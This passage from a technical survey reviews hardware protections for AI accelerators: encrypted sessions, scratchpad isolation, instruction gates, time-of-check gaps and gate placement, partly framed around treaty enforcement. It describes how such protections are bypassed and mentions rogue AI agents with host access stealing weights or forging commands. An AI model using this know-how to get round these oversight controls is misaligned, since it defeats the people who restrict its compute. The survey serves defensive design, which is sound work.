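GuardNN, the accelerator that Hua and colleagues proposed in 2020 and revised in 2022, takes this idea furthest. The host chooses which instructions run and in what order, but nobody has to trust it. No instruction sends secret data out of the accelerator unencrypted.

This is practical because accelerators need few instructions. Google's first TPU had about a dozen, five of them important. GuardNN protects secret data even if someone has tampered with the program, which a CPU usually can't do because a protected program on it can output any data it can read.

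A session has four steps:

1. The remote user checks the accelerator's certificate and agrees on a session key with it. The accelerator erases all keys and data from the previous session and picks a new key for encrypting its off-chip memory.
2. The user sends the weights and the input, encrypted with the session key. The accelerator decrypts them internally and re-encrypts them for storage in off-chip memory.
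3. The host issues the computing instructions. Anything the accelerator writes to memory is encrypted.
4. An export instruction re-encrypts the result with the session key, and the host passes it to the user.

The security automaton had to reject the sequence LOAD_SECRET, COMPUTE, EXPORT. GuardNN can let it run because the host receives only ciphertext. The host could open its own session to get a key it knows, but opening the session would erase the secret first.

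The memory encryption shows how the design can use an untrusted host's help. To encrypt a block of data P, the accelerator combines it with a pad by XOR, a bitwise operation that undoes itself when repeated:

C = P ⊕ AES_K(address ‖ version).

The version number must change with every write. If the accelerator used the same pad for two values P₁ and P₂, anyone could XOR the two ciphertexts to get P₁ ⊕ P₂. The accelerator therefore keeps the write counters itself. For reads of intermediate results, the host supplies the version number, so the hardware doesn't have to track the schedule. If the host supplies the wrong number, the accelerator computes the wrong pad and decrypts the block to nonsense. It encrypts this again before anything leaves the chip, so the host can ruin the result but learns nothing.

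The user has to turn on integrity protection to detect a ruined result. The accelerator then checks its off-chip memory for tampering and signs hashes of the input, weights, output and instruction sequence.

GuardNN assumes that one user owns both the input and the model. With two owners, encryption would not be enough. If a customer held the key for outputs, an accomplice on the host could run a single layer on an identity matrix, and the output would be that layer's weights.

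Hua and colleagues also argue that the accelerator's timing and memory accesses reveal nothing about the data. This is true of conventional networks but not of mixture-of-experts models, because someone watching the memory addresses could see which experts the model used. Hua and colleagues exclude power consumption and electromagnetic emissions, which other researchers have used to recover inputs and weights from accelerators.

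The prototype ran on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip, and protected only confidentiality. This protection slowed four image-recognition networks by 0.2% to 3.1%, mostly because the encryption engines were slower than the memory. The FPGA could not attest its own configuration, so the prototype shows that the design works and how much overhead it adds, but it is not itself a secure device.

Integrity protection existed only in simulation, on a model of Google's TPU. The paper's text gives the average overhead of both protections during inference as 1.05%, but a table gives a factor of 1.05, or 5%, for one network, so the 1.05% may be a mistake. Both figures are much lower than the 25% overhead of conventional memory protection in the same simulation.

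The trusted computing base, including the accelerator's own design, is about 21,800 lines of code, compared with 4.1 million decompiled lines for Apple's compiler.

### Cheaper encryption and its risks

Much of the later work aims to reduce the overhead of encryption and integrity checks. *SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two shortcuts that fail. One is to reuse a pad within a block. An AES engine produces 16 bytes of pad at a time, so a 64-byte block needs four pads. Using one pad for all four quarters would save hardware, but if one quarter contains only zeros, its ciphertext is the pad itself, and an attacker can decrypt the other three.

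The second shortcut, for integrity, is to XOR the check codes of all the blocks in a layer and store only the total instead of every code. XOR ignores order, so an attacker could shuffle the blocks without changing the total. Xuan and colleagues include each block's position in its code, so shuffling the blocks changes the total.

SeDA's solution to the first problem looks unsafe, at least in its basic form. AES expands its main key into a series of round keys, and SeDA XORs the shared pad with a different round key for each quarter. If two neighbouring quarters contain the same data, such as zeros, the XOR of their ciphertexts is the XOR of two consecutive round keys. AES computes each round key from the previous one by simple, reversible steps, so this value is enough to work out the main key. SeDA's reported 12% reduction in overhead comes from performance simulations, which wouldn't reveal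 such a flaw.

A talk abstract from the University of Washington describes Sorbet, a fabricated AI accelerator with comprehensive memory protection that modestly increases energy use and chip area.

### Guarding memory and the scratchpad

Encrypting off-chip memory does not separate programs inside the chip, where data is in plaintext. The sNPU design by Feng and colleagues addresses this problem. It divides tasks into secure and non-secure ones, which can run on the same NPU at the same time.

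The usual way to restrict a device's access to main memory is an IOMMU, a unit between the device and memory that looks up every address in a page table. An NPU moves so much data that these lookups add significant overhead. The DMA engine splits a contiguous 64 KB copy into 1,024 64-byte packets, and the IOMMU checks each one. The IOMMU keeps recent translations in a small cache, but on a miss it has to read the page table in memory.

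sNPU's memory guard checks the copy once, before the DMA engine splits it up. The guard has two kinds of register. Translation registers map a whole tile of input, weights or output to its place in physical memory. Checking registers contain the ranges of physical memory that the task may use, with permission to read or write. This works because an NPU handles only a few large, contiguous pieces of data at a time. A kernel that jumped around memory unpredictably would get less benefit.

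In tests on six neural networks, an IOMMU with four cached translations reduced throughput by nearly 20%, and one with 32 reduced it by nearly 10%. The guard eliminated this loss and made about 5% as many translation requests.

For the scratchpad, sNPU adds an ID bit to each line of storage, with 1 for secure and 0 for non-secure. Each core has an ID bit too. In a core's private scratchpad, two rules apply:

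- A core can read a line only if their bits match.
- A core can write to any line, and the line then takes the core's bit.

Suppose a secure task leaves decrypted weights in a scratchpad line and a non-secure task runs next on the same core. The hardware lets the non-secure task read the line only after writing to it, which overwrites the weights. This blocks attacks like LeftoverLocals without clearing the scratchpad between tasks. Saving and restoring the scratchpad at every tile slowed programs by about 25%. In a scratchpad shared by several cores, non-secure cores cannot read or write secure lines.

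One bit for each 128-bit line adds 0.8% to the storage, consistent with the measured increase of about 1% in on-chip memory. But one bit separates only two groups. Two ordinary applications both have the bit 0, so one could still read what the other left behind. Feng and colleagues note that more bits would allow more groups. Eight groups would need three bits per line, which would add 2.3% to the storage.

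Cores also send data directly to one another over an on-chip network, and a compromised scheduler could place a hostile task on the receiving core. In sNPU, the first part of each message contains the sender's ID bit, and the receiving core rejects the message if that bit doesn't match its own. The check added no delay. Programs took nearly 20% less time to run with the direct network than when they passed data through protected main memory.

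These limits work only if the registers and ID bits are set correctly. A small monitor in the secure part of the CPU sets them, using instructions that no other software can execute. The monitor also contains the code verifier described earlier, which checks hashes for secure tasks only. The monitor has 12,854 lines of code, most of them cryptographic, while the driver for one open NPU design has more than 630,000. The design does not cover physical attacks or side channels, which are leaks through effects such as timing.

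### Confinement on existing chips

sNPU needs new hardware. Two later systems from the same institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University run on development boards with existing NPUs. Both protect a language model on a phone from the phone's own operating system. They use TrustZone, Arm's trusted execution environment (TEE), meaning hardware-isolated execution that protects code and data from the rest of the machine. TrustZone divides the processor into a normal world and a secure world. The main obstacle is that both worlds need the NPU, and its driver is too large to trust.

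Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TZ-LLM*, split the driver. The large part, some 60,000 lines including the Linux code it relies on, stays in the normal world and handles scheduling and power. About 1,000 lines in the secure world launch the protected jobs. To hand over the NPU, the secure driver follows a fixed order:

1. It cuts the normal world off from the NPU's control registers.
2. It waits for any running job to finish.
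3. It gives the NPU access to protected memory.

If it waited before cutting off access, the operating system could start a job between the two steps. That job would still be running when the NPU gained access to the model, and could copy the weights out.

The untrusted scheduler still chooses when each protected job runs, so before launching a job, the secure driver confirms that it exists, has not already run, and has the next sequence number. This stops the operating system from inventing, repeating or reordering jobs. Text generation was 1.3% to 4.9% slower than without protection. The operating system can still see how long jobs take and how large the model's arrays are, which Wang and colleagues think could reveal the model's structure but not its weights.

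*FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the existing driver whole and sandboxes it. A monitor of about 4,500 lines runs below the operating system and controls the page tables. When the NPU switches to protected mode, the monitor hides the driver and the NPU's registers from the operating system. It also changes the NPU's own page tables so that the NPU can reach only protected memory. A job that tried to copy weights to ordinary memory would have no valid address for it.

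Switching modes takes 0.21 milliseconds, and launching a job takes 1.28 milliseconds instead of 1.26, an overhead of 1.59%. Text generation slows by about 3% on average. Wu and colleagues exclude side channels, physical attacks and denial of service. They argue that data left in the driver from normal use can't affect a protected job, because each launch starts afresh. It is less clear what would happen if an attacker had changed the driver's code before the switch. The NPU's page tables should still stop the weights from leaking, but the job's results might be wrong.

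The two groups disagree about how to protect main memory. TrustZone can protect only a few contiguous regions, and assembling 8 GB of contiguous memory took 6.4 seconds on Wu and colleagues' board. Page tables can protect scattered memory, which took only 0.6 seconds to assemble, but they slow every other program by about 2%. Wang and colleagues therefore use contiguous regions and hide the delay by loading the model in stages. Wu and colleagues use page tables and turn them off when no protected job is active. Before turning them back on, a component in secure memory verifies the monitor's hash, so the confinement itself depends on a simple admission check.

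### Apple's exclave and the timing channel

Apple has shipped hardware confinement for its Neural Engine, according to Bryngelson's *Security and isolation*. The M1 has a secure mode that gives one client the engine to itself. The engine finishes its outstanding work, turns off and on again, and starts with nothing left over from earlier clients. On the M5, programs run in an exclave that the operating-system kernel can reach only through a narrow message channel. The exclave can access only seven separate sets of address translations for clients and 32 regions of memory.

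Bryngelson tested data isolation on the M1 by running three processes at the same time, each with a different network. Each process compared its outputs with the correct answers 3,000 times. All 9,000 checks passed, so there was no sign of one program's data reaching another.

The M1 engine still had the timing channel described earlier. A busy neighbour raised a small program's median time from 152 to 355 microseconds, enough to signal perhaps 20 to 50 bits a second. Bryngelson found that copying large amounts of memory on the CPU changed the delay by only 4 microseconds, so the delay comes from waiting for the engine, not from competition for memory.

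Even the smallest competing job added about 178 microseconds. Making the job 64 times larger raised the total only from 333 to 395 microseconds. An observer can therefore tell when another program is using the engine and roughly how often, but learns little about the size of each job.

Address checks can't close this channel, because neither process touches the other's memory. The M5's exclave adds a barrier around memory, but Bryngelson measured the channel only on the M1. If M5 clients still take turns on one engine, they can probably still time each other. The available remedies are to give each client fixed time slots or to run jobs at a constant rate whether or not there is work to do, and both waste capacity.

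### Checking every instruction against tags

Memory guards and page tables protect whole regions, so they won't stop a program from running past the end of one buffer into the next if it is allowed to use both. Tags can prevent such overruns. The hardware attaches a label to each piece of data and checks the labels as each instruction runs.

CoreGuard, from the US company Dover Microsystems, is a commercial design of this kind that grew out of a US defence research programme. It is a second processor that sits beside the main one. McLellan (2021), in *Dover and Cadence*, explains that the main processor sends CoreGuard each instruction with its data, and CoreGuard checks them against a set of rules called micropolicies. If an instruction breaks a rule, CoreGuard stops it before it can do damage.

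One rule catches buffer overflows. When a program asks for memory, CoreGuard gives the new buffer and the pointer to it the same "colour". Suppose a red buffer occupies bytes 4096 to 8191 and the next buffer is blue. If the program uses the red pointer to write to byte 8192, the colours differ and the write fails. Another rule stops private data from leaving the system, and only encryption removes the "private" label. The security automaton enforced the same export policy, but CoreGuard attaches the labels to the data in hardware.

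The checks seem to slow ordinary processors only slightly. Some stall the processor for a cycle or two, and EEJournal reports that Dover, the vendor, puts the typical slowdown at 1%.

The nearest known application to an accelerator is a demonstrator that combines CoreGuard with Cadence's Tensilica LX7, a digital signal processor, on an FPGA board. Intel's NPU also contains programmable signal processors, so the demonstrator is relevant to that part of an NPU, but it doesn't show that CoreGuard could protect the matrix units. Other accounts of CoreGuard are about embedded processors. The chipmaker NXP (2018) announced that it would introduce CoreGuard in future platforms, and Turner (2026), in *The next cybersecurity battleground is inside the processor*, still cites that agreement, along with 17 patents and tests by government attack teams.

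Tagging every value would be difficult in a matrix unit. One tile of Intel's NPU can perform about 4,000 multiplications per cycle, so the hardware might have to compare thousands of tags in that time. Checking one label per block when a descriptor starts an operation would take far less work, but it would miss errors inside a block.

*GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and Stephenson, 2025) observes that GPU programs use memory differently from CPU programs and proposes a small hardware buffer for looking up the limits of each allocation. With help from the compiler, the system catches accesses outside an allocation or to memory the program has already released, and slows programs by 2.3% on average. A version that needs no recompiling slows them by 2.2%. The approach suits an NPU's programmable cores better than its fixed-function units, which don't run ordinary code.

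### Which harms need a gate

Confinement and admission checks overlap on theft of data, but not on much else:

| Harm | What a gate needs to stop it | What confinement can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading another job's main memory | a check of every address | refuse the access |
| Reading leftovers in the scratchpad | a record of what earlier jobs left | refuse the read, using ID bits |
| Exporting decrypted weights | a record of the order of instructions | encrypt every export |
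| Overrunning a buffer within one job | a proof about bounds | refuse the access, using tags |
| Returning wrong results | a hash or proof of the program | nothing by itself |
| Running a forbidden training job | an approved list or a declared computation | nothing |
| Signalling through timing | control over when jobs run | nothing, unless jobs have fixed time slots |

For the first three harms, confinement is better than a gate where the hardware supports it. A gate's designers have to anticipate each way of stealing the weights, including combinations of approved operators. Encrypted export also works against operator sequences that nobody has thought of. An AI agent with administrator rights on the host could choose any operators and would still get ciphertext.

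By contrast, the owner of a forbidden training job runs it on their own data in their own memory, so every access is legitimate. GuardNN would protect that job from interference just as it protects any other. A treaty restricting training therefore needs a gate that controls which code is admitted, however well the chip isolates its users.

Confinement also requires protecting its own controls. sNPU's memory guard is useless if an ordinary program can rewrite the guard's registers. If a chip's scheduler can write to addresses supplied by the host, as Intel's can, some mechanism must ensure that those addresses never belong to guard registers.

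Hardware confinement can also prove faulty after the chip has shipped. Intel relied on hardware to screen commands for its graphics copy engine until researchers found a way around it, and the fix was to check those commands in software.

Confinement can also simplify the gate. If the hardware encrypts all exports with a key the host doesn't have, the gate can drop the secrecy labels that the export automaton needed. The gate then has less code to verify, which helps it meet Anderson's third requirement.

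## Closing every other route to the hardware

A gate that checks instructions cannot protect the accelerator if instructions can reach the compute units by even one other route. Anderson required that the check always be invoked, which security engineers call complete mediation.

Control settings matter as much as instructions, and on a simple accelerator they are the whole program. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) presents a prototype gate for a matrix-multiplication engine on a reconfigurable chip. The processor starts a job with 12 register writes: six for the addresses of the activations, weights and output, three for the matrix sizes, two for control settings, and one to start. Changing the output address sends the result to the wrong place.

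### Seven routes

Each of these routes can carry instructions or settings to an accelerator, and every measure for closing one still requires the designer to assume something.

| Route | What closes it | Assumption left over |
|---|---|---|
| Driver queue | Only the gate can write to the queue and the doorbell | The gate also checks the commands that a queue entry points to |
| Direct register writes | No address available to the processor leads to the accelerator's registers | Nobody can change the address map |
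| DMA from other devices | A filter in front of every device that can start a transfer | A trusted component sets the filters, and no device lacks one |
| Firmware loading | The accelerator copies firmware into internal memory and verifies its signature before running it | The signing key is safe, and the signed firmware has no exploitable flaw |
| Debug and management interfaces | The manufacturer disables them permanently or puts a cryptographic lock on them | No working interface remains, and the unlocking key is safe |
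| Resumption after reset or power-down | Everything starts blocked until trusted software has set up the gate | Untrusted software cannot do the setting up itself |
| Work the accelerator launches for itself | Such launches go back through the gate, or the hardware forbids them | The accelerator cannot write to memory that holds commands |

Software can guard the driver queue against ordinary applications. In *Guardian* (2024), a system for sharing GPUs, one manager process has exclusive access to the GPU, and applications send their requests to it. But a compromised host controls the manager too. Graviton, an earlier research design, defends against a compromised host by encrypting commands. *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (2022) explains that Graviton's driver can't write to the protected command channel because it doesn't have the key. Graviton requires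 changes to the GPU, and its developers could only emulate those changes in software.

The best protection against direct register writes is to give the processor no address for the accelerator's registers. On El-Hadedy's chip, the processor can address the gate's registers, but the accelerator's registers appear only in the gate's own address space. The processor's second port into the reconfigurable logic is disabled. Anyone who can load a new configuration could change this wiring. An ordinary NPU wouldn't have this weakness because its wiring is permanent.

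Closing the same route on an existing product is messier. Nvidia's H100 GPU has a confidential mode meant to protect a customer's work from the owner of the server. In this mode, a firewall blocks the host from most control registers. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) tested the firewall in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by reading every fourth byte of the GPU's 16 MB register window, about 4.2 million reads. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations returned something else. Nvidia has not published what those registers do. The test is only indirect evidence for a gate, because a zero could mean a blocked register, an empty location or a register that contains zero. The scan also did not test writes, which a gate has to stop.

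A CPU's memory protection does not restrict DMA, though it can seem to, so DMA is easy to overlook. *Design of Access Control Mechanisms in Systems-on-Chip with Formal Integrity Guarantees* (Mehmedagić, Fadiheh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a DMA engine bought from a dishonest supplier. The CPU confines its own programs to permitted memory, but the engine is a separate component that can change any part of memory. Debug modules can also start their own transfers.

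A filter's position can affect whether it can tell devices apart. *AKER* (Restuccia, Meza and Kastner, 2021) puts a wrapper directly in front of each device, which delays each transfer by one clock cycle. The paper compares this with a commercial chip's filter at the memory end. The network between the devices and the memory had dropped the labels identifying each sender, so that filter could not tell three accelerators apart or give each one a private buffer.

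In a machine with several GPUs, each GPU is also an outside device to the others. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the confidential mode encrypts the links between GPUs as well as the link to the CPU. Encryption helps against someone tapping the links, but not against a compromised GPU that has the keys.

A reset can undo a gate's setup. The wrapper by Restuccia and colleagues starts in a mode that blocks every request until a trusted component has configured it. El-Hadedy's gate loses its key and its record of used jobs in a reset, and it rejects every job until someone loads and locks a new key. Hostile software could defeat this by resetting the chip and loading its own key. El-Hadedy therefore requires trusted software to control the reset, the clock and the configuration, but the prototype doesn't enforce this.

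Work that the accelerator launches for itself never passes through the driver. On Nvidia's GPUs, for example, a running kernel can launch other kernels. The H100's confidential mode has a controlled version of this for some memory-management commands. At startup, the GPU verifies signed commands that set up 16 launch channels. Each channel then fetches encrypted commands, decrypts them into protected memory and runs them. The signature covers only the setup commands, so encryption has to protect the commands fetched later.

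Disclosed flaws suggest that designers tend to miss routes next to the main one, such as Intel's graphics copy engine. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found that the GPU's control processor receives encrypted commands, but that some of the bookkeeping around them was open to the host. This might let the host interfere with the order of the commands. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

Data coming back from the device can also be dangerous. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that Nvidia's driver used values written by GPU components in dozens of places without validating them. An IOMMU limits which memory a GPU can reach, but not how the driver uses the values it reads from that memory. An attacker who exploits such a flaw can take control of the host and reopen any route that the designer closed only in host software.

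### The gap between check and use

Even when the gate is on the only route, the NPU can run a different program from the one the gate approved if anything can change the commands in memory between the check and the NPU's fetch. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

Even a very short gap between the check and the NPU's fetch of the program leaves enough time to replace the checked code. El-Hadedy's gate takes a median of 3.6 microseconds to check a job and issue its register writes. In that time, a device writing 32 GB a second could overwrite 115 KB of memory, nearly twice the size of a 64 KB kernel. The gap can also reopen during the job if the NPU fetches the program again, for example when it resumes after another job has interrupted it.

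An attacker may not need to change the program's bytes. If the NPU uses a page table to translate addresses, changing the table can make an approved address lead to a different program. *SAGE* (2022), which describes a way for software to check the state of a GPU, notes that the check finishes before the GPU schedules the user's kernel, so the GPU could run an attacker's kernel instead. Checking immediately before launch narrows these gaps but doesn't close them.

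#### Copying the program

The most direct remedy is a private copy:

1. The gate copies the program into memory that only the gate can write to, along with any other code the program points to.
2. It checks the copy.
3. The NPU fetches instructions from the copy and nowhere else.
4. The memory stays closed to everyone else until the job finishes.

The gate must copy the code before checking it, so that the NPU runs the same bytes that the gate checked. If the gate checked the original and then copied it, the code could change between the two steps. On the H100, a security processor likewise copies the first firmware image before verifying its signature.

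Intel's graphics driver also copies commands before checking them, which stops applications from changing them after the check, but a compromised operating-system kernel can still write to the copy. On-chip memory is a better place for the copy because neither the operating-system kernel nor the Rowhammer attack that broke Native Client can reach it. The drawback is that a 64 KB program takes up 64 KB of that memory. Copying should add little time, since a gate that hashes the program has to read all of it anyway.

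A variant builds the program in protected memory from the start. In Wang and colleagues' TZ-LLM, the secure driver prepares each protected job's commands and page table there. The phone's operating system never has write access to them, so there is no need to copy them or revoke its access.

#### Locking the pages

A gate can avoid copying the program by locking it in place. It removes write access to the program's pages, waits for any writes in progress to finish, and then checks the program. It restores write access when the job ends.

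Many components might write to the pages. The CPU's page tables restrict only programs on the CPU. The IOMMU restricts devices, but the operating system normally configures it, so a compromised host could undo the lock. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025), which presents a method for detecting malware in a machine's memory, lists ways to keep devices from interfering with a check. The checker can stop their DMA queues, hold the devices in reset, or use on-chip memory that DMA can't reach. A malware check needs these measures only briefly, but a gate would need them until the job ended, and the NPU needs DMA for its own data during that time.

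Locking therefore removes the gap only if it covers every component that can write to memory, throughout the job. Anyone who controls a component it misses can still exploit the gap.

#### Hashing at fetch

The NPU could instead hash the program as it arrives, but as with the hash chain, a single comparison at the end would come too late to prevent a substitution.

Dividing the program into blocks and hashing each one separately solves the problem. For a 64 KB kernel in 4 KB blocks, the approver supplies 16 hashes, or 512 bytes. The hardware reads each block into an internal buffer, hashes it together with its position to prevent reordering, and passes the instructions on only if the result matches the approver's hash.

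This version removes the gap even if the NPU fetches a block several times. The program can stay in memory that anyone can write to, but the list of hashes needs protected storage. At 2 GB a second, hashing a block takes about two microseconds, and the NPU would wait at least that long at the start of each block unless it fetched ahead.

#### Accepting only authenticated instructions

The remaining remedy is to have the hardware accept only instructions with a valid tag, a short check value that nobody can compute without a secret key. If an attacker changes the instructions on the way, the tag no longer matches.

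In El-Hadedy's prototype, a separate board approves each job by encrypting its 12 register writes and adding a sequence number and a tag. The processor delivers the encrypted job to the gate but doesn't have the key. The gate decrypts the job into an internal "quarantine" buffer. If the tag is valid and the sequence number is higher than any it has accepted, the gate records the number as used and then performs the writes itself, with the start command last. The gate ignores any attempt to change the job while processing it.

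Authentication removes the gap only in combination with a private copy, so the quarantine buffer matters as much as the key. In a software model, El-Hadedy joined the first writes of one approved job to the remaining writes of another. A gate that authenticated each write separately accepted all of them, and in 8,000 of 11,000 attempts the accelerator started a job that nobody had approved. In the other 3,000, the mixture happened to match an approved job. Requiring consecutive sequence numbers prevented the start, but the first writes had already reached the accelerator. Nothing got through when the gate held back the whole job until it had checked everything.

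On the real chip, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs from 100 runs of a small language model and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones. A sealed job took about 13 microseconds to start, compared with 3 for an unprotected one. At 10,000 launches a second, the extra 10 microseconds would take a tenth of every second. In the prototype, where jobs are longer, the gate's overhead was 0.5% to 1.4% of a job's running time.

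The design would need changes before it could protect an NPU like Intel's. A queue entry there contains only the address of the commands, so the gate would have to seal the commands as well. The 208 descriptors of the matrix multiplication would take 13 KB at 64 bytes each, but the prototype's buffer holds only 256 bytes.

The prototype also accepts a new job as soon as it has written the previous job's last register, even if the accelerator is still running. In the tests, the software waited for each job to finish, but hostile software might not, and the settings of two approved jobs could then overlap. El-Hadedy leaves this problem to future work.

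What a valid tag proves depends on who has the key. In El-Hadedy's design, it proves that the separate board approved the job. In the H100's confidential mode, the driver in the customer's virtual machine has the keys, so a tag proves only that the command came from that machine. An AI agent that took over the virtual machine could authenticate any command.

For an NPU, a private copy in on-chip memory looks like the best default because it needs no new keys and is the simplest to verify. Authentication is worth adding when the approver is on another machine and the host has to carry the approval.

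### Looking for a missed route

A table of routes to the hardware will omit any route its author does not know about. Designers can look for missing routes by analysing the hardware description, the source code from which software tools generate the circuit.

Information-flow analysis is one way to find routes to the hardware, including those nobody anticipated. A tool labels every value that comes from an untrusted component and follows the labels through the circuit. If a label reaches a register that the component should not be able to influence, there is a route.

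Restuccia and colleagues wrote rules of this kind for their wrapper. Under one rule, no information that a device sends during a reset may reach the memory. They used 18 templates to generate 316 specific rules for the wrapper alone. They generated another 1,438 for its connection to OpenTitan, an open-source security chip that configures it, and 76 for a system with two devices and three memories. They checked all the rules in simulation, so the results cover only the situations their tests produced.

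Mehmedagić and colleagues replace the simulation with a proof. Their method compares two copies of the same chip, in which the trusted parts start in the same state but the untrusted parts may contain anything. For any two runs 1 and 2 and any time t, the proof has to show that

trusted₁(t) = trusted₂(t) and inputs₁(≥ t) = inputs₂(≥ t) ⟹ outputs₁(≥ t) = outputs₂(≥ t),

where the inputs are those of the whole chip and the outputs are those of its trusted parts. If the outputs ever differ, only the untrusted parts can have caused the difference, so there must be a route from them.

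A solver searches for any starting state that would break the rule within a few clock cycles, so the designer doesn't have to imagine the attack first. When it finds one, it shows which part of the circuit let the influence through. Some of the solver's examples start from states that the chip can never reach, and the designer has to rule these out by hand.

*UPEC-Driven Design of Access Control* (Mehmedagic, 2023) reports a test of the method on OpenTitan, to which the researchers had added access control and some deliberately malicious components. They needed 19 rounds of checking and patching, over three person-months, before the proof succeeded. Evidently, people trying to build secure access control kept leaving routes open. The design had 14 million bits of state. Checks took about five minutes on average and 11 hours at most, so the method is practical for a chip of realistic size.

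The proof for OpenTitan shows that untrusted components have no influence on a protected operation. A gate needs a slightly different rule because the host must influence the NPU to submit jobs. The host should be able to influence the compute units only through the gate, and only after a successful check. Restuccia and colleagues' rules include exceptions of this kind, allowing information to pass when the wrapper is active and the request is legal.

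El-Hadedy proved 33 properties of the gate's hardware description, including that it never writes to the accelerator without a valid tag. The proof covers every possible sequence of inputs but assumes that the cipher works correctly. A solver completed it in about 15 seconds. El-Hadedy also planted 12 faults in the design, one at a time, and the proof failed for each, as it should.

But the proof assumes a single reset at the start, so it doesn't cover later resets, which are one of the seven routes. It also doesn't cover the wiring around the gate. The evidence that no other route exists is the address map produced by the design tool and an inspection of the software. For this prototype, the evidence for complete mediation is therefore weaker than the evidence for the gate's internal behaviour.

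OpenTitan's *Access Control Range Check (AC Range Check)* describes a filter that compares each request with a set of permitted address ranges. OpenTitan's developers present it as simpler to implement and verify than IOPMP, a more general filter for RISC-V chips.

Outsiders can rarely do any of this for a commercial NPU, because they don't have the hardware description. Even research designs are often closed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 51 designs for trusted execution on accelerators and found that source code had been released for only 12. Islam and colleagues report that no standard platform exists for testing the security of AI accelerators. Analyzing the hardware description can also miss routes that exist only in the finished product, such as a debug connector the manufacturer forgot to disable.

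### The NVDLA's configuration port

Nvidia released the hardware description of the NVDLA, its neural network accelerator, as open source, so anyone can examine the control interface. *Integrating NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA) with RISC-V SoC on FireSim* (2019) explains that the host programs all the main processing blocks through a single configuration port. That makes the port a natural place to check settings.

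In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined the module that receives requests at this port and forwards them to the rest of the accelerator, to see whether the module itself checks who sent each request. An automated system based on language models listed what needed protection, described the threat, and wrote a set of tests, which the researchers ran in simulation.

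The tests sent 31 requests. Eighteen each went to a different address, one of them unused, to see how much of the accelerator was reachable. Eight were writes in rapid succession to the block that controls access to main memory. The other five were individual reads and writes, mostly to blocks involved in moving data.

The module forwarded 30 of the 31 requests (29 writes and one read) without checking the sender's privileges. It also accepted the remaining request, to the unused address, but passed it to a dummy destination that the tests did not monitor. The module's ready signal to the sender stayed on throughout because the design sets it permanently to "ready".

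The source code explains the result, which makes it convincing for this module. A request has 50 bits: 16 for the address, 32 for the data, one to distinguish reads from writes, and one to indicate whether the sender wants a response to a write. None of them identifies the sender, so the module can't base a decision on who sent the request. Thirty-one tests are enough to show that the module has no such check, although they couldn't prove that a check always works.

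Hasan and colleagues tested the NVDLA in isolation and do not claim that products containing it are vulnerable. The module may rely on a filter elsewhere on the chip. *Bare-Metal RISC-V + NVDLA SoC for Efficient Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes a system in which the accelerator's registers occupy a 1 MB range of the processor's addresses, and ordinary load and store instructions can program them. Unless something else restricts that range, any program on the processor can control the accelerator. A chip with a gate in front of the port could use the same module safely.

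Hasan and colleagues suggest three fixes, none of which they built or tested: a filter in front of the module, an extra field in each request to identify the sender, or a "ready" signal that stays off until an authorisation check succeeds. The filter looks best for a gate because it leaves the accelerator unchanged. But it would have to check each job as a whole, because El-Hadedy's experiment shows that individually approved writes can form a job that nobody approved.

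## Where the gate sits and how it is protected

A filter in front of the NVDLA's configuration port would be part of the accelerator chip. Designers could also put a gate in the driver, the firmware, the memory system or the network card. Its position determines which instructions it can inspect, which attackers it can withstand, and whether it can be added to existing chips.

| Position | Strongest adversary it survives without an enclosure | What it sees | Retrofit? |
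|---|---|---|---|
| Host driver | untrusted program | each submission and who made it | yes, by software update |
| Device firmware | compromised host | commands from the host and much of the device's state | yes, if the vendor signs it |
| Block on the chip | compromised host, and an owner without chip-editing tools | potentially every instruction on its way to the compute units | no |
| Separate chiplet | compromised host | whatever crosses the link between the two dies | no |
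| Memory interface | compromised host | reads and writes of off-chip memory | no, for memory inside the package |
| Controller on the PCIe link | compromised host | everything that passes between host and accelerator | yes, for accelerators on cards |
| Network card | compromised host | traffic between machines | yes |

The second column assumes that the gate has no flaws of its own and that the designer has closed the other routes.

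A gate in the host driver is the easiest to install, but it fails if the host is compromised. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, describes a critical 2025 flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, host software that gives isolated programs access to a GPU. The flaw let a program break out of its isolation, which is a first step towards taking over the host.

The host cannot directly alter the firmware if the device accepts only signed versions. Petrie and Aarne report that each Nvidia GPU has 10 to 40 small RISC-V cores. Some of them run the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the driver and has full access to the GPU, including its memory controllers. A gate there could stop any operation on the GPU, but a flaw in other code on the same processor could give an attacker the same access. For a laptop NPU such as Intel's, a firmware gate is the only retrofit that still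 works if the host is compromised, because the NPU shares a chip with the CPU and no one can insert another device between them.

A new block on the chip could sit directly in front of the compute units, where it would also catch work that the accelerator launches itself. A chiplet, a small separate die in the same package, is easier for another company to make and for outsiders to audit. But the link between the dies is more exposed to probing than wires inside one die. The compute die must also be unable to run without the chiplet, or an attacker could remove it. Both options need the chip designer's cooperation.

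A gate at the memory interface can inspect the code and the weights but can't identify who submitted the job. It also misses instructions that the accelerator fetches from an on-chip cache. *Helios Secure Processor IP*, a 2026 datasheet from General Dynamics Mission Systems, describes a commercial product for CPUs that sits in this position, between the processor and the memory controller. It encrypts and authenticates every read and write, with keys that change on each write. The datasheet pairs the unit with RISC-V cores and lists cryptographic separation of instructions from data, which should make it hard to get the processor to run data as code. These are the vendor's claims, and the product doesn't cover NPUs.

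### Nvidia's network card

Cloud companies already use network cards as security boundaries. Amazon's Nitro cards, for example, isolate customers' virtual machines from one another. In September 2026, Nvidia announced something similar for AI agents. *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a system in which the agents run on ordinary processors and a BlueField-4 network card sits on each machine's only path to the model. The card has its own processor, so it can enforce rules even if the host is compromised.

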